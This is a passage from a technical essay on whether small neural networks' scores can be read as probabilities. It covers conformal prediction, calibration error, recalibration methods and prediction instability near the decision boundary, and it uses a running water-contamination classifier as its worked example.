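*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability depends on a choice of what to take into account. On this view, a probability is useful if it correctly predicts how many events in a set will happen, even though it doesn't identify which ones. This is enough for a water company that handles thousands of samples and cares equally about each. If the middle-band error rate holds, the company can expect about 45 errors in every 100 samples in that band and plan its laboratory budget accordingly. The rate is less useful to a family whose only well produced sample B.

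### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one, which lets it guarantee how often the set includes the correct label, whatever the network and the data look like. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a version that works with any trained classifier.

Suppose the engineer wants the set to contain the true class 95% of the time, and uses the 200 labelled samples to choose a score cutoff rather than as a test set. For each sample, the engineer computes one minus the score of the true class, which is large when the network was badly wrong. The engineer then sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95 × 201, rounded up to 191. The 184 correct answers have values below 0.5, and the nine errors in the middle band have values between 0.5 and 0.65, so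 the 191st value is in that range. If it is 0.60, the set for a new sample contains every class with a score of at least 0.40.

Sample A gets the set {contaminated}, and so does sample C. Sample B gets {contaminated, clean}, since its two scores are 0.55 and 0.45.

The guarantee holds because a new sample from the same source is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list, so its value is among the lowest 191 of 201 with a probability of at least 95%. This is true however good or bad the network is, but the 95% is again an average over all samples. On the 200 labelled samples, the sets miss the true class nine times. Seven of those misses are the errors outside the middle band, so the extra label helps with samples like B but not with confident mistakes.

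*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. Patients would like the 95% to hold for people with exactly their characteristics. Vovk proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions if the exact inputs have no chance of repeating.

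The proof uses a region around sample B's readings that is so small that the 200 labelled samples almost certainly miss it. If all water with readings in this region were clean, the guarantee would require the method to include "clean" in B's set at least 95% of the time. If all of it were contaminated, the same would apply to "contaminated". Neither change would affect the labelled samples if they miss the region, so the method would treat B the same way in both cases. It must therefore include each label at least 95% of the time, which means its sets for B must contain at least 1.9 labels on average. A program that ignored the readings could do just as well by giving both labels 95% of the time and none otherwise.

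The proof works only if the true probability can jump between neighbouring readings. If the probability changes smoothly, nearby samples carry information about B, and with enough data a method can approach the per-case guarantee. Anyone who judges a case by its nearest neighbours is assuming some smoothness of this kind.

### Guarantees for groups

Guaranteeing the hit rate for every group above a certain size is still too demanding, as Barber and colleagues prove for predictions of numbers rather than classes. A 95% hit rate in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population requires answers about as vague as those needed for a 99.5% hit rate overall. A 99.5% overall hit rate is enough because even if all the misses fell in a single group that made up 10% of the population, they would be only 5% of that group.

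Guarantees are feasible for a limited number of groups that the engineer names in advance. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and fixes it by sorting the values separately within each group. The same fix works for classes, so the engineer can guarantee a 95% hit rate for contaminated water and for clean water separately. Each group needs its own labelled cases, and with 18 or fewer, the 95% rule has to include every label. The 200 water samples could therefore support at most ten groups, and the middle band, with 20 samples, would have just enough to be one.

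Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give a method that covers, for example, every sufficiently large group of cases within some distance of a given point. Such groups are closer to what a patient means by "people like me". The guarantee holds for any amount of data, but the answers are reasonably precise only when there are many labelled cases relative to the complexity of the groups.

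*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) groups cases by the network's confidence and by a measure based on distances to training cases, because ordinary conformal prediction fails most often when a network is confident and wrong. With large image classifiers, this method generally made hit rates more even, including across skin types, even though it had no information about skin type.

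All these methods require choosing the groups before counting the errors. If the engineer had picked the limits of 0.35 and 0.65 after seeing where the 16 errors were, the 45% would probably be too high, and neither the Wilson interval nor a conformal guarantee for that band would hold.

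## How far do small networks' scores stray from observed error rates, and can they be corrected?

To compare scores with error rates, you sort test cases into bins by confidence, then calculate the mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the mean confidence. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

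Sorting the 200 water samples with laboratory results into three bins gives these numbers:

| Confidence | Samples | Mean confidence | Share right | Errors | Errors implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 20 | 0.58 | 55% | 9 | 8.4 |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 10 | 0.88 | 80% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 170 | 0.9965 | 97.1% | 5 | 0.6 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

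ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − mean confidence|.

For the water network, this is 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.85 × 0.026 = 0.029, so its confidence is off by about three percentage points on average.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

A small bin hardly affects the ECE, however large its gap. Sample A, with a confidence of 0.881, is in the bin with ten samples. If the network had got six of those ten wrong instead of two, the ECE would only have risen from 0.029 to 0.049. Some studies therefore also report the largest gap in any bin, but that number often comes from the bin with the fewest cases, where chance has the most influence.

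Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a network gives ten answers at 0.7 that are all right and ten at 0.9 of which four are wrong, the 20 answers have a mean confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80%, so a bin that holds them all shows no gap. For this reason, Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, warn that a low ECE doesn't establish calibration at any particular point. They also note that ECE depends on the choice of bins and can be low for a network whose predictions carry little information. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day has an ECE of about zero if it rains on about half the days.

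With few test cases, the ECE is usually too high, because chance moves the share of correct predictions in each bin up or down, and deviations in both directions add to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated network with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 would still have an average ECE of about 0.07 with 200 test cases in ten bins, and about 0.007 with 20,000. Chance affects the water network's ECE less because most of its confidences are close to 1, but a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would still have an ECE of about 0.016.

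That makes the 0.029 hard to interpret by itself, so the individual bins are more useful. In the bin with ten samples, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of correct predictions runs from 49% to 94%, which includes the mean confidence of 88%. Only the top bin shows clear evidence of overconfidence, because its mean confidence of 99.65% is above its interval of 93.3% to 98.7%.

### What studies have found

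Evidence from before deep learning suggested that neural networks were well calibrated. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, trained ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training cases for each. The neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely, and recalibration seemed to help a little on only one problem. The result somewhat overstates how well calibrated a typical network is, because they trained networks of many sizes and drew the diagram for the best-calibrated one on each problem. Someone who trains a single network on 300 cases can't count on it being as well calibrated.

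In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained LeNet, a five-layer image classifier from the 1990s, and ResNet, a modern design with 110 layers, on 45,000 small pictures in 100 classes. LeNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049 and ResNet's was 0.165. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

This doesn't show that small networks are calibrated and large ones aren't. LeNet is small only next to ResNet, and it had far more training data than the networks at issue here. Guo and colleagues also tested a three-layer network that sorts documents by topic. It had an ECE of 0.080 after training on 9,034 articles from one collection and 0.009 after training on 4,388 from another. The network was wrong on only 3% of the test articles in the second collection, which leaves little room for a large ECE. Both results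 come from the same shallow design, so depth alone doesn't determine how well calibrated a network is.

Small networks can also be underconfident. In *Prediction Scores are not Probabilities*, a two-layer network learned an artificial version of the two-switch task and was about 95% accurate overall. Its answers with scores of about 0.80 were always right, while those with scores near 0.5 were right about half the time, matching their scores. The validation set was 50 times as large as the training set, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but this is still one network on one artificial task. Kirven says this network was relatively well calibrated compared with one trained for the highest possible accuracy.

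Small networks are sometimes very well calibrated when the problem is simple or the data plentiful. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods, four of them based on neural networks, on artificial data with two inputs, and found all six well calibrated. *Beyond Logistic Regression* reports an ECE of 0.003 for a tiny network that predicts rainfall in three classes. The data set had about 145,000 samples, and training used dropout, which switches off random units at each step to limit overfitting.

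The results were much worse in a study of drug candidates. In *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict whether a chemical compound acts on a given protein. They tried hidden layers of 5 to 130 units. Their data covered 7,619 compounds for the liver enzyme CYP3A4, 2,917 for the enzyme MAO-A and 9,558 for the heart protein hERG. The average ECE over ten repetitions was 0.180 for CYP3A4, 0.238 for MAO-A and 0.076 for hERG.

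These networks are small only in their number of hidden units. Each compound is represented by a fingerprint of about 32,000 numbers, so even a network with five hidden units needs around 160,000 weights, many times the number of compounds. Friesacher and colleagues also made the test deliberately hard by keeping clusters of similar compounds together when they divided the data, so that the test compounds differed chemically from the training compounds. The high ECE therefore reflects unfamiliar compounds as well as overfitting, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

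The best example of clear underconfidence comes from materials science. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheunert, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, to recognise a crystal's orientation from an electron diffraction pattern, using a very large set of simulated patterns. They found the networks "very underconfident", meaning that the answers were right much more often than the confidence scores implied. These networks aren't small, but they show that neural networks aren't always overconfident.

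Khan and Misri (2026) studied small training sets in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their model is large, a pretrained text classifier with about 395 million weights, but they fine-tuned it on as few as 143 labelled texts and tested it on 1,065. Between 143 and 2,818 training texts, the ECE ranged from 0.041 to 0.096 with no steady trend, and the model was overconfident at every training set size.

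The length of training affected the ECE more than the number of texts did. With 143 texts, going from 4 passes through the data to 54 raised the ECE from 0.067 to 0.206. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, which could be due to chance. With 564 texts, longer training raised the ECE from 0.053 to 0.131. Each comparison rests on a single run, but both are consistent with scores continuing to move towards 0 and 1 after the network has learned most of what it can from its training cases.

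Khan and Misri also replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. With 10% wrong labels, the ECE was 0.064, almost the same as the 0.070 with clean labels. But mean confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy for the model trained on clean labels and 4.6 points below accuracy for the model trained on partly wrong labels. ECE doesn't show this difference because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

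The comparison model was a logistic regression trained on counts of words and letter sequences in the same texts. With all 2,818 texts, it was 85.9% accurate and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.159. Some of its scores must have been too low, since overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.141 at that accuracy.

An engineer therefore has to measure whether each network is overconfident or underconfident. A network with many weights and few training cases is more likely to be overconfident, but lowering every confidence on that assumption would have made the crystal networks' scores worse. At a minimum, the engineer should compare mean confidence with accuracy on labelled cases from outside the training set, both overall and within a few confidence bins.

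### Platt scaling

Recalibration passes the network's scores through a correction curve without changing its weights. An engineer fits the curve on labelled cases that the network didn't train on. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the curve is, and a more flexible curve needs more cases.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, by minimising the cross-entropy loss on those labelled cases:

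new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × logit + b))).

This is the formula that corrected the water network for a different mix of cases, with a in place of γ and b in place of log δ. b shifts every logit by the same amount, so it can change the predicted class of cases near the boundary.

The labelled cases need to be separate from the training set. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) allows fitting on the original training data, but Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana warn against it. The risk is greatest with a small training set. If the network separates its training cases perfectly, the best-fitting curve on those cases is a jump from 0 to 1, which makes every score more extreme.

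The same jump can appear when the separate set is small and happens to contain no mistakes. Platt's method guards against this by softening the labels. With N contaminated samples and M clean ones in the set, the fit uses a target of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for contaminated samples instead of 1, and 1/(M + 2) for clean samples instead of 0. In a region where 5% of samples are contaminated, 100 labelled samples would include about five contaminated ones, so their target would be 6/7, or 0.86. Softening the labels this much prevents absurd scores, but it also has a large effect on the result. The estimate of b would depend heavily on whether the set contained three contaminated samples or eight.

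Platt scaling can also do harm because its curve has a fixed shape. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, shows a multilayer perceptron, the ordinary kind of small network, whose calibration became worse in several score ranges after Platt scaling. Applying the formula to logits, as above, helps because a = 1 and b = 0 then leaves every score unchanged, so a calibrated network can stay as it is. No choice of a and b does that when the formula is applied to scores.

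### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T, and divides every logit by it. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the three water samples change as follows:

| Sample | Logit | Score | Logit divided by 2 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| C | 19 | 0.999999994 | 9.5 | 0.99993 |

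All three flags and the accuracy stay the same, as they do when the output unit's weights are doubled. The crystal networks needed temperatures of 0.41 and 0.35, which more than double their logits.

If each of the 200 water samples had the mean confidence of its bin, the best-fitting temperature T would be about 1.6, and A's new score would be 0.78. This temperature depends largely on the five errors in the top bin. With two errors there, T would be about 1.3 and A's score 0.82. With eight, T would be about 1.9 and A's score 0.74. Chance could easily produce either number of errors, so 200 labelled samples are enough to show that the network is overconfident but leave the size of the correction rather uncertain.

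With 40 labelled samples, the engineer would expect only one error in the top bin. More than a third of such sets would contain no errors there, and so no evidence that the highest scores are too high. Khan and Misri included a temperature correction in their training procedure, and with 143 texts they had only 14 cases for fitting it. The ECEs they report were measured after that correction.

Adjusting the scores with one or two fitted numbers can remove most of the measured error when there are enough cases. In the table, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, and Friesacher and colleagues used Platt scaling. The recalibration case counts for the three proteins are estimates based on one fifth of the compounds.

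| Network and task | Cases for recalibration | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, pictures | 5,000 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet with 110 layers, pictures | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Three-layer network, first document collection | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Three-layer network, second document collection | 1,097 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| One hidden layer, CYP3A4 | about 1,500 | 0.180 | 0.042 |
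| One hidden layer, MAO-A | about 580 | 0.238 | 0.057 |
| One hidden layer, hERG | about 1,900 | 0.076 | 0.010 |

Some of the remaining error for MAO-A may be due to chance, because the test set also had only about 580 compounds. Each of these recalibration sets is larger than the entire data set used to build many small networks.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, more flexible corrections did worse when they had too many numbers to fit. One method multiplies the logits by a full matrix, which has about 10,000 numbers for 100 classes. Fitting it on 5,000 pictures raised ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255.

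### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the correction curve never goes down. It finds the non-decreasing step function that fits the labels with the smallest squared error. The usual procedure sorts the labelled cases by score and starts each one at its own label, 1 for contaminated and 0 for clean. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the procedure merges the two by replacing both with their average, and it continues merging until the values never fall.

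Suppose six samples, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method averages them, giving corrected scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Any new sample that scores at least as high as the fifth now gets a corrected score of exactly 1, based on only two samples. The two middle samples also get the same corrected score, although the network ranked one above the other.

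Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured how much data isotonic regression needs to match Platt scaling. They varied the recalibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases and averaged the squared error over the eight problems. With fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, Platt scaling beat isotonic regression for all nine kinds of classifier they plotted. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Neural networks were well calibrated to begin with, so neither method helped them much even with thousands of cases, and both made their predictions worse when the set was small.

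For a network with only a few hundred labelled cases in total, the practical options are temperature scaling, Platt scaling, and sometimes no correction. If chance alone could explain the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, a correction is as likely to add error as to remove it. A correction also requires two sets of labelled cases, one to fit the curve and another to check that it helped. In a small project, those cases might be more useful for training.

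The correction also works only for cases like those used to fit it. *A Decision-Oriented Calibrated Screening Workflow for Tylosin Derivatives* describes classifiers that predict whether variants of an antibiotic will work against two kinds of bacteria. Recalibration lowered the ECE for both bacteria in internal tests, but on a new series of compounds, the recalibrated scores were too high for one and too low for the other. Friesacher and colleagues' correction may have held up better because they fitted it on compounds that were chemically different from the training set.

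### The order of the cases stays the same

All three methods pass every score through one curve that never goes down, so a water sample that scores higher than another for "contaminated" can't score lower afterwards. Friesacher and colleagues measured ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen active compound scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. For CYP3A4, this chance was 0.768 both before and after Platt scaling, even though the ECE fell by more than three quarters. Averaging the scores of several networks trained from different random starts raised the chance to 0.796, which is possible because the average contains information that a single network's score doesn't.

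With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder cases by confidence, since softmax depends on all the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 2, 0 and 0 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the confidences are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. But the new confidence still depends only on the logits and the temperature, so two cases with the same logits get the same confidence.

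The water network gives the readings (1.0, 0.5) and (4.0, −2.5) the same score, so at a temperature of 2 both get 0.731. That may be a good average for the two, but no recalibration curve can give them different probabilities, even if flags on one are correct and flags on the other are often wrong. This is another case of grouping loss, and finding it requires examining the readings themselves.

Sample C has a similar problem. Its readings are unlike any in the training set, but its score stays above those of A and B at every temperature. Lowering C's score to 0.881 would take a temperature of 9.5, which would also lower A's score to 0.552 and B's to 0.505.

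## Why do cases near the decision boundary need individual scrutiny?

Temperature scaling changes sample B's score but never removes its flag, whereas a small change in the readings can. B's readings are (0.4, 0.2). If the first sensor had read 0.1 lower and the second 0.05 lower, B's logit would have been −0.1 instead of 0.2 and its score 0.475 instead of 0.550, so the network would have classified the water as clean. The same change would lower sample A's score from 0.881 to 0.846, so A would still be flagged.

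The distance from a case to the boundary is the size of its logit divided by the logit's steepness, if no hidden unit switches on or off between the case and the boundary. When the first reading is larger, the water network's logit rises by 2 for each unit of either reading, so its steepness is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. B is therefore 0.2/2.83 = 0.07 standard deviations of the training data from the boundary, and A is 0.71 standard deviations from it.

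The sigmoid widens the difference because its slope, score × (1 − score), is 0.25 per unit of logit at a score of 0.5 but only 0.105 at A's score. The same change in the logit therefore moves a score more than twice as far at the boundary as at A.

B is just as sensitive to the weights. If training had produced an output bias of −1.3 instead of −1, B's score would again be 0.475. In the invented test of 200 samples, more than half of the errors were in the band around 0.5, so cases like B deserve a closer look. The right response depends on why a case is near the boundary, and the reason varies from case to case.

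### Why a case can be borderline

The classes may overlap. If half of all samples with B's readings are contaminated, a score near 0.5 is correct, and more training data would not change that. A third sensor might separate the contaminated samples from the clean ones, and a laboratory test would show whether B is contaminated.

The readings may be noisy. Suppose the true values for some water are exactly B's, and each sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 24% of measurements would then put the sample on the clean side of the boundary. Averaging four measurements halves the error, which lowers the share to about 8%. For water with A's values, the network would practically always give the same answer. The remedy for B is to measure it again, because more training samples wouldn't make the sensors more precise.

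Training cases may be scarce around B. The boundary runs between the clean samples and the contaminated ones, and if few samples lie in between, one or two of them can determine its position. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, found that in image classifiers much larger than the networks at issue here, pictures of the same class formed dense clusters and the boundary ran through the sparse space between them. More training cases can fix this scarcity, especially if they come from the region around B.

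Finally, the label may be vague. Suppose "contaminated" means that a pollutant exceeds a legal limit, and half of the training labels follow an old limit and half a new one. Some water samples between the two limits are then labeled contaminated and others are not. More samples with the same mixture of labels would only teach the network that mixture more precisely. To fix the problem, someone has to choose one limit and relabel the existing samples to match.

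Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from building the model epistemic, or reducible, and the rest aleatoric, or irreducible. These names can mislead when applied to a single case. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, count measurement noise as aleatoric, and a larger training set does not reduce it, but someone who still has the water sample can reduce it by measuring again.

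### Networks with the same accuracy disagree about particular cases

If scarce training cases leave the boundary's position partly to chance, networks trained on different samples should disagree about the cases near it. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, tested this with a small network that had five inputs, one hidden layer of 40 units, and 281 weights and biases. They used simulated data, so they knew each case's true probability, and set the decision threshold at about 0.53. They trained the network 100 times, each time on a new sample of 500 cases, and applied all 100 versions to the same 10,000 test cases. They repeated this with 5,000 training cases, and again with one fixed training set, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which training uses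 the cases.

The accuracy hardly varied. With 500 cases it was 73.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between versions. The answers to individual cases varied much more:

| True probability | Range of scores, new 500 cases each time | Pairs that disagree, new 500 cases | Pairs that disagree, new 5,000 cases | Pairs that disagree, same 500 cases, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
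| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.38 | 8.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.39 | 36.9% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.39 | 36.1% | 14.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.36 | 7.6% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The range of scores is the width of the interval that holds the middle 95% of a case's 100 scores. The next three columns give the percentage of network pairs that put the same case in different classes. This percentage peaks at about 50%, when the networks split evenly. A value of 36.9% corresponds to a vote of about 76 to 24.

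Scores varied widely at every probability level, but the predicted class changed only near the threshold. For a case with a true probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the scores covered a range of 0.28, yet almost all stayed on the same side of the threshold.

Ten times as many training cases reduced the range for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 from 0.39 to 0.13. The extra data narrowed the zone in which answers flip but didn't remove it. Flips also occur in models other than neural networks. Logistic regression with six weights gave conflicting answers in the same band 30.4% of the time with 500 cases and 10.4% of the time with 5,000.

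In Miller and Blume's results for the small network in the 0.4 to 0.5 band, changing only the random seed produced a range about a quarter as wide as new training data did with 500 cases, and about half as wide with 5,000. These results only loosely support their description of the two sources of instability as comparable. An engineer who tries a few seeds on one data set will therefore see only part of the instability.

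Real patients' risk estimates can be just as unstable. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used records of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted a regularised logistic regression with eight inputs, then refitted it on 500 resampled versions of the data. For a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2, the refitted models gave estimates between 0.15 and 0.25. When they repeated this with a random subset of 500 patients, 35 of whom had died, the estimates for a patient with the same original risk ranged from about 0 to 0.8.

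The models' ability to rank patients did not reveal this. In 95% of refits of the 500-patient models, the chance that a patient who died had a higher estimated risk than one who survived was between 0.77 and 0.82. With a threshold of 0.1, some patients with an estimated risk of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a refitted model.

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues simulated training sets of 50 to 5,000 people with one informative input and ten useless ones. In the smaller sets, one person's estimated risk often ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. They used regression models, but a network with a hidden layer usually has more weights to estimate from the same cases.

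Formulas for the minimum size of a training set usually aim for stable results across a whole population, and precise estimates of individual risk may need more cases. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives a method for estimating, before data collection, how many cases those individual estimates would need. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* extends sample-size calculations beyond standard regression to any modelling method.

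### How many cases are affected?

The share of cases with an arbitrary answer depends on how many lie near the boundary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of a data set and measured how often two of them agree about a case. If B₁ models choose one class and B₀ choose the other, out of B in total, the agreement, which they call self-consistency, is

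1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Agreement is 1 when the models vote unanimously and about 0.5 when they split evenly. It was measured for random forests, which combine many decision trees, on COMPAS, a set of records that researchers use to study predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. About half of the test cases had an agreement below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. For that quarter, a model trained on a different sample was about as likely to give the opposite prediction as the same one.

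In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) searched directly for models that disagree. For each case, they found the most accurate linear classifier that gives the opposite answer to the best one. They counted the case as ambiguous if that classifier's error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Across eight data sets on rearrest and missed court dates, with between 5,380 and 114,522 cases each, 4% to 53% of people were ambiguous. In the COMPAS data on rearrests, 44% were ambiguous, and switching to a single similarly accurate classifier could change the answers for 17%.

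They also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different amounts of regularisation, as an engineer might in practice, and found that only 10% of the people in the COMPAS data were ambiguous across those models. Agreement among retrained models can therefore hide disagreement that a deliberate search would find. But a rival model constructed to reverse one person's prediction may be one that nobody would otherwise have built, so the 44% is a better measure of what the data permit than of what usually happens.

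When two classifiers disagree on a case with two possible classes, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than the sum of their errors. For example, two water networks that each make 16 errors on the same 200 samples can disagree on at most 32 of them. Higher error rates allow more disagreement, and the best classifier for the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of the time.

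A model that is too simple can also cause disagreement. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cases of the two-switch problem, in which the class depends on whether exactly one switch is on. The four combinations of switches are equally common, and each of four linear classifiers gets a different one wrong. All four are therefore 75% accurate, but any two disagree on half the cases, and there is no case on which all four agree. Adding a hidden layer would help here, but collecting more data wouldn't.

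Models with the same inputs and similar overall performance can lead to different decisions. Yusufujiang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer to data on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. Both models ranked patients equally well, and their reliability diagrams looked good. Doctors want to miss very few clots, so the threshold was 0.02. At that threshold, the logistic regression detected 98% of the clots and the network 82%, although the network produced far fewer false positives. About 5% of the patients whom the network scored below 0.02 did have a clot, so its scores were too low in the region that mattered for the decision.

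### Do a case's neighbours get the same answer?

Retraining tests how an answer depends on the training data. To test how it depends on the readings, one can change the readings slightly and run the same network again. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, do this for classifiers that assign short stretches of DNA to one of three viruses. Each stretch has 101 letters, and its neighbours are the 404 stretches that differ from it in one letter. "Boundary status" is the number of other classes that appear among the neighbours' answers. "Neighbor similarity" depends on the share a of neighbours with the same answer as the case itself:

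neighbor similarity = 1 − √(1 − √a).

It is 1 if all neighbours get the same answer and 0 if none do. The square roots make it sensitive to small amounts of disagreement, so if just one of 404 neighbours gets a different answer, it falls to 0.96.

Water readings are continuous, so an engineer would have to decide what counts as a neighbour. The sensors' error is a natural choice. With an error of 0.1 on each sensor, about 76% of B's neighbours get the same answer as B, which gives B a neighbor similarity of 0.64, compared with 1 for A.

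One of the four classifiers that Karr and Ruane tested was a neural network with a single hidden unit. With reasonable training data, at least about a fifth of the DNA stretches had a neighbour with a different answer. A low value can reflect either the case or the classifier, and *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) suggests looking at the whole set of values to tell which. If many cases have values near 1, a low value probably reflects something about the case, especially if other classifiers also put it on their boundaries. If all values are low, the problem is probably in the classifier or its training data.

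High agreement between a case and its neighbours doesn't mean that the network's answer is right. When Karr and Ruane added a few hundred stretches of DNA from unrelated organisms to the training data, the network stopped predicting two of the three viruses. The decision boundary almost disappeared, so nearly every case agreed with its neighbours, but many of those answers were wrong.

### Retraining the network and counting votes

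A network with a few hundred weights usually trains in seconds, so retraining it 200 times is practical. Riley and colleagues recommend at least that many repetitions of a procedure called the bootstrap. With 500 training cases, the engineer randomly draws 500 times, putting each case back before the next draw. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The engineer then trains a network on this sample and records its score for B. Each time, the engineer also has to redo any choices that went into the original network, such as the number of hidden units or when to stop training. Otherwise the result will look more stable than it is.

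If 116 of the 200 networks flag B, that 58% share is not the probability that B is contaminated. If 60% of samples with B's readings were contaminated and the training set were enormous, all 200 networks would flag B, and they would be wrong about the 40% of such samples that were clean.

The vote on B could be 116 to 84 whether the 200 scores are close together or far apart, so the spread of the scores adds information. If they all lie between 0.45 and 0.65, the training data determine B's score fairly well, and the classes probably overlap near B, whether because of the water, the sensors or the labels. If they run from 0.1 to 0.95, the training data don't determine B's score well, and more training cases from that region could settle it.

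Cooper and colleagues gave no answer when agreement among the models fell below 0.75, which with 101 models means fewer than 87 votes for the same class. On a census data set called Old Adult, single random forests had an average error rate of 17%. The combined vote was wrong on 8% of the answered cases and would have been wrong on nearly 40% of the unanswered ones. But this rule can leave many cases unanswered. On COMPAS, almost half would have missed the cutoff.

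The retrained networks can vote unanimously for a wrong answer, because they all learn from the same cases and labels. If the laboratory mislabelled every sample from one river, they would probably all repeat the mistake.

### Averaging over plausible weights

Instead of counting votes, the engineer can average the scores. In 1992 David MacKay, a physicist who worked on Bayesian methods for neural networks, gave a shortcut that needs only one trained network. The training data are usually compatible with many sets of weights, and each set gives a case a slightly different logit. If these logits follow a bell curve around the network's own logit z, with variance s², the average score is approximately

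moderated score = sigmoid(z / √(1 + πs²/8)).

MacKay calls this the moderated output. The variance can be estimated from the retrained networks or from how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

If s² is 4 for sample A, √(1 + πs²/8) is 1.60. Dividing the logit by this lowers it from 2 to 1.25, and the score from 0.881 to 0.777. With the same variance, B's score drops from 0.550 to 0.531.

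Temperature scaling also divides the logits, but by the same number for every case. Here each case has its own divisor, so the order of the cases can change. For example, a sample with a logit of 1.5 and a variance of only 0.25 has a moderated score of 0.807, which moves it from below A to above A.

The moderated score always stays on the same side of 0.5 as the original score, so it changes no answers when the threshold is 0.5. At other thresholds, averaging can change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would want a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted logistic regression estimates his risk at 0.051, but the average over resampled models is 0.047. MacKay's formula would have moved the estimate up instead of down, because it moves every score towards 0.5. It assumes that the plausible logits are centred on the fitted model's logit, but half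 of the resampled estimates for this man were below 0.043. When retraining takes little compute, averaging the retrained models' scores avoids that assumption.

Averaging also requires keeping all 200 networks, and their answer may be harder to explain because they may rely on the inputs in different ways. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) therefore trained a single network with an extra penalty for differing from the predictions of networks trained on resampled data. Their networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. On data from 4,434 people in a heart study, an ordinary network's risk estimates were on average 0.088 away from the median of the resampled networks, and the penalty reduced this to 0.057. Averaging all the networks came closer still, and the three approaches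 ranked people about equally well. A prediction close to the median is reproducible but can still be wrong.

### Isn't a score near 0.5 enough of a warning?

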